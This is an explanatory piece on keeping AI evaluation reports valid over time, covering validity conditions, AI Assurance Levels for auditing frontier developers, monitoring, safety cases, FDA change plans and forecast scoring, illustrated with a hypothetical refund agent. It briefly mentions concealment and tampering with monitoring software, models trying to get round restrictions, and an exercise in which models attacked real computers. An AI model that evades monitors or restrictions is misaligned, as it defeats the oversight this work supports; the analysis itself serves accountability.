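By November the maker may have replaced version 4.2 of the refund agent with version 4.5 but left the March report unchanged on its website. A retailer who finds the report there can't tell whether it still applies.

Brundage and colleagues want evaluators' reports to include validity conditions, the assumptions that must stay true for a report's conclusion to remain usable. If one fails, the finding would automatically lapse until someone rechecked it.

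### Four conditions for the refund agent

The evaluator who tested version 4.2 could attach these conditions to its result:

| Condition | Event that breaks it | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is version 4.2, running on the language model named in the report | The maker changes either one | Send the same 200 fraudulent requests, and a set of honest ones, to the old and new versions |
| The agent can look up orders and pay refunds of up to £100 | Someone adds a tool or raises the limit | Try new attacks aimed at the tool or the higher limit |
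| Customers are members of the public buying clothes, and write in English | The retailer starts selling to other shops, or in Germany | Test the agent on messages from the new customers |
| The agent handles up to 30,000 refund requests a month | A busier month | Estimate total losses again, and check that staff can still review the refunds the agent flags |

The retailer's losses grow with the number of requests, even if the agent behaves as it did in March. If 2.5 per cent of 30,000 monthly requests are fraudulent, the agent handles 750 fraudulent requests a month. The top of the range that the March test supports is a payout rate of 6 per cent. At that rate, and at £100 per payout, the retailer loses £4,500 a month. In a month with 60,000 requests and the same share of fraud, it would lose £9,000.

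Somebody also needs to notice when any of these conditions fails. The retailer knows how busy its shop is, but only the maker knows when it changes the language model, so the contract should require the maker to tell the retailer. Other relying parties need to learn of such changes too. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could run a public tracker of each frontier developer's auditor and latest audit conclusions, and update it when something material changes.

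A model's version number can stay the same while the setup around the model changes. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". Examples include new instructions, a looser filter, or a rule that sends some users to a different model at certain times of day. The first condition should therefore refer to a saved copy of the whole configuration.

Conditions can also be too strict. If every change of wording cancelled the report and a retest took two weeks, a maker that updated its agent weekly would never have a valid report. Accountants use thresholds to decide which errors matter, but Brundage and colleagues note that AI has no agreed equivalent for deciding which changes require a new certificate.

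The evaluator could run a short automatic test after small changes and keep the full test for a new language model or tool. But the short test will miss modest declines. Suppose version 4.3 pays eight fraudsters that 4.2 refused and refuses two that 4.2 paid, so the number of fraudsters paid rises from six of 200 to 12. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as eight to two about 11 per cent of the time.

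### The four AI Assurance Levels

An evaluator who has only sent messages to the agent must rely on the maker's claim that customers get the same version. For frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an audit relies on the company's own statements. The costs below are their rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss | Cost |
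|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Requests to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Some access to the model's internals, samples of logs, records of computing use, interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
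| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to every model, and authority to examine any system or decision | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring software | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on the chips themselves | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

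Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, not yet feasible. To rule out a hidden training run, an AAL-3 auditor would have to account for how the company uses its computing power, which is technically hard, and would need cryptographic records to back up the figures. AAL-4 would also require hardware that can prove what it has run, and destructive tests on sample chips to look for tampering. They guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

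The OpenAI pilots and METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are closer to the first two levels, because their published terms don't give evaluators the right to examine anything they choose.

### Does a higher level improve prediction?

The levels mostly measure how hard it would be for a company to mislead its auditor, by accident or on purpose. An AAL-4 audit of the refund agent's maker could establish almost beyond doubt that version 4.2 paid six of 200 fraudsters and that customers were using version 4.2 that week. It would not show what new stories fraudsters will invent after the audit.

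Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a report is wrong when it is published, and a 30 per cent chance that some change makes it useless within six months, whether or not it was correct.

| Arrangement | Chance that the retailer is relying on a bad report after six months |
|---|---|
| Basic audit | 37% |
| Deeper audit that cuts the initial error to 2% | 31% |
| Basic audit, with monitoring that catches two-thirds of changes | 17% |
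| Both | 11% |

With these figures, monitoring helps more than a deeper audit because change after the test is the larger risk. A deeper audit would help more if the company had strong reasons to hide something.

The higher levels include more monitoring, and under AAL-3 a certificate would automatically lose force after a material change. Deeper audits might also improve prediction, since a company that followed its release procedure this time may be more likely to follow it next time. But nobody has yet compared forecasts from audits at different levels with what happened afterwards.

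### Monitoring, incident reports and safety cases

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company about as often as that part changes. Auditors would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and look at training runs, releases and serious incidents as they occur. Software would monitor the parts that change fastest, such as the model's behaviour and settings, and raise an alert when they depart from what the auditor certified.

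The retailer could do a small version of this by sending the live agent 50 of the evaluator's messages every morning, with payments going to a dummy account. At 10p a message, this would cost about £1,800 a year. It would soon expose an unannounced update that made the agent much worse, but not a fraud that the evaluator never thought of.

To catch new frauds, the retailer has to watch real refunds, and it may learn about the frauds late. The story described in the previous section raised the payout rate from 3 to 31.5 per cent. At that rate, an agent receiving 25 fraudulent requests a day would make about eight bad payments daily. If the retailer discovers a fraud only when a parcel has not come back after three weeks, the agent will have made about 165 bad payments, worth up to £16,500, before the retailer discovers the first.

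US federal agencies already have guidance on checking AI systems after they buy them. Ho and colleagues describe a 2025 memo that calls for "quality-assurance surveillance plans", which set measurable outcomes and give government staff a more active part in checking those outcomes.

Incident reporting reveals failures that no test covered, and it lets customers pool what they know. If the agent reveals an address once in 100,000 conversations, a retailer with 20,000 conversations a month will see one leak every five months on average and may attribute it to bad luck. Fifty such retailers reporting to the same place would see about ten a month. An incident can also lead to a better test, as when Anthropic built a simulation of the exercise in which its models had attacked real computers. But people report only the failures they notice and are willing to admit, so a month with few reports doesn't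 prove that the agent is safe.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Engineers use them for systems whose failure could kill people. The main claim for the refund agent might be that fraud will cost the retailer less than £5,000 a month, and it would depend on four others:

- The agent pays at most 6 per cent of fraudsters, according to the March test.
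- No refund exceeds £100, because the payment system rejects larger ones.
- The shop receives at most 750 fraudulent requests a month, according to last year's records.
- Staff will notice a rise in the payout rate quickly enough to keep that month's losses under £5,000.

Multiplying the figures in the first three claims gives £4,500. The fourth claim looks doubtful because fraud is discovered three weeks late, and a retailer that had seen only "six of 200" might never have asked about it. The retailer can also use the argument to see what to check after a change. For example, a busy December undermines the third claim, but the March test does not need to be repeated.

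A safety case can be persuasive but still wrong, particularly if the developer writes it and leaves out an awkward possibility. Under AAL-2, auditors would verify most or all parts of a developer's safety cases. Brundage and colleagues also want research on safety cases for whole companies, because systems that are safe separately can be dangerous together.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

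The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that reads scans or monitors patients. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews certain future changes when it authorises the device, and the manufacturer can then make them without applying again.

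FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides such a plan into three parts. The manufacturer first lists the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, with pass marks fixed beforehand. Finally, it assesses the risks and benefits. If an update fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the update, unless it can trace the failure to something outside the plan. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.

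One of the agency's hypothetical examples is an alarm for intensive care patients. Its manufacturer plans to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms while still catching nearly as many emergencies. An update that does this can go ahead. In a second scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict emergencies before they begin. That might be a better product, but the plan didn't include a way to test such predictions, so the manufacturer would have to apply again before advertising them.

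Fibresolve is software that examines chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its second version also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The study plan allowed the new version to be at most 10 percentage points worse than the old one.

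| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with the disease that it detected | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Share of other patients that it correctly cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The new version passed, since even the lower ends of both intervals are well within the limit. There is only weak evidence that it is better, because the gain in detection comes from three patients. Using the same patients made the comparison fair, but their records date from 2005 to 2018, so the study can't show how well either version works on patients today. Several of the researchers work for Imvaria, which makes Fibresolve.

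The choice of comparison matters when a maker releases many updates. If the test allows each update to be 10 points worse than the version before it, three updates could lower performance by 30 points without any of them failing. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the version just before it.

The refund agent's maker and evaluator could agree on a similar plan in March. A new version could keep the report's endorsement if it paid no more than eight of the same 200 fraudsters, refused no more than 2 per cent of honest customers, and kept the £100 limit. A version that paid 12 fraudsters would not go to the retailer. Adding a gift-card tool would be outside the plan and would need a new evaluation.

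The comparison with medical devices fails in several ways. The FDA can seize a device whose manufacturer has departed from its plan, whereas the retailer can rely only on its contract. Fibresolve's testers could also compare its answers with diagnoses, 95 per cent of which were supported by surgical tissue samples. And lung disease does not change in response to better detection software.

The biggest difference is in the changes. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that a manufacturer can test. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says a plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement". Yet the refund agent's maker may replace its whole language model several times a year, perhaps because the supplier has withdrawn the old one. A fixed set of 200 messages might not test whatever is new about the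 replacement.

Few device manufacturers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 had one. The study's researchers could not identify why so few manufacturers used them.

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the provider defined the change during the first assessment. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law does not specify how detailed that definition must be. A provider could try to cover almost any update with a vague description.

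### Scoring evaluators on their forecasts

Buyers could also judge evaluators by how well they predict failures. Before an agent goes on sale, each evaluator would state the probability of a defined failure, such as the agent paying more than 5 per cent of fraudsters in its first six months. An independent party would later record whether the failure occurred.

The Brier score is a common way to grade such forecasts. It counts a failure as 1 and no failure as 0, squares the difference between that number and the stated probability of failure, and averages the results. Lower scores are better. For example, three evaluators might assess the same ten agents, two of which fail.

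| Evaluator | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% for the two agents that failed, 10% for the rest | 0.026 |
| B | 20% for every agent | 0.160 |
| C | 1% for every agent | 0.196 |

Evaluator B knew how often agents fail but could not tell which ones were more likely to. Evaluator C, which might have been trying to please the makers, did worst. The score is designed so that evaluators expect the best result, which is the lowest score, when they report what they believe. An evaluator that believes the chance of failure is 20 per cent can expect a score of 0.160 if it says so, and about 0.183 if it says 5 per cent.

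This gives an evaluator a reason to be accurate without requiring it to pay for losses, as a guarantor would. All evaluators should forecast the same agents, or some will choose easy ones. The forecasts also have to assume the product stays unchanged, because an evaluator that correctly warns of a fault will look wrong if the maker then fixes it.

Scoring evaluators on their predictions works badly for rare disasters. Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance each year of leaking the whole customer database. A careful evaluator puts the risk at one in 1,000, and a reckless one puts it at one in 100,000. If they both assess 100 such agents for a year, there is a 90 per cent chance that no database leaks, in which case the reckless evaluator gets a slightly better score. They would need to assess about 3,000 agents to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one leak in a year. Only a handful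 of developers build frontier models, so a catastrophe from one of those models might be the first useful data point.

Evaluators could instead forecast more common warning signs, such as how often a model tries to get round a restriction. OpenAI made predictions of this kind for GPT-5.4 and could check them within weeks. Still, a good record of forecasting small failures may be weak evidence that forecasts of large ones are reliable if the two have different causes.

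### The price of checking again

All these methods except a one-off safety case need money and access long after the original test. If the March report cost £40,000 and the maker released a new version every month, 12 retests at £3,000 each would nearly double the first-year bill. The evaluator would also need continuing access to the agent's settings and to customers' conversations, which contain personal information.

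A longer relationship also makes the evaluator more dependent on the maker's fees and goodwill. For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to provide the money. They also say the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

Even well-funded monitoring and incident reporting will catch some failures only after they have hurt someone. FDA asks manufacturers whether they have a plan to return devices to an earlier version, and the retailer should ask the maker the same question. Restoring version 4.2 would stop the losses from a faulty update, and the retailer could probably absorb the refunds it had already paid. But restoring the old version could not undo the harm if the agent had given a shopper's address to a violent former partner. To prevent that harm, the retailer could use ordinary software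 to block the agent from reading any address except the current customer's.
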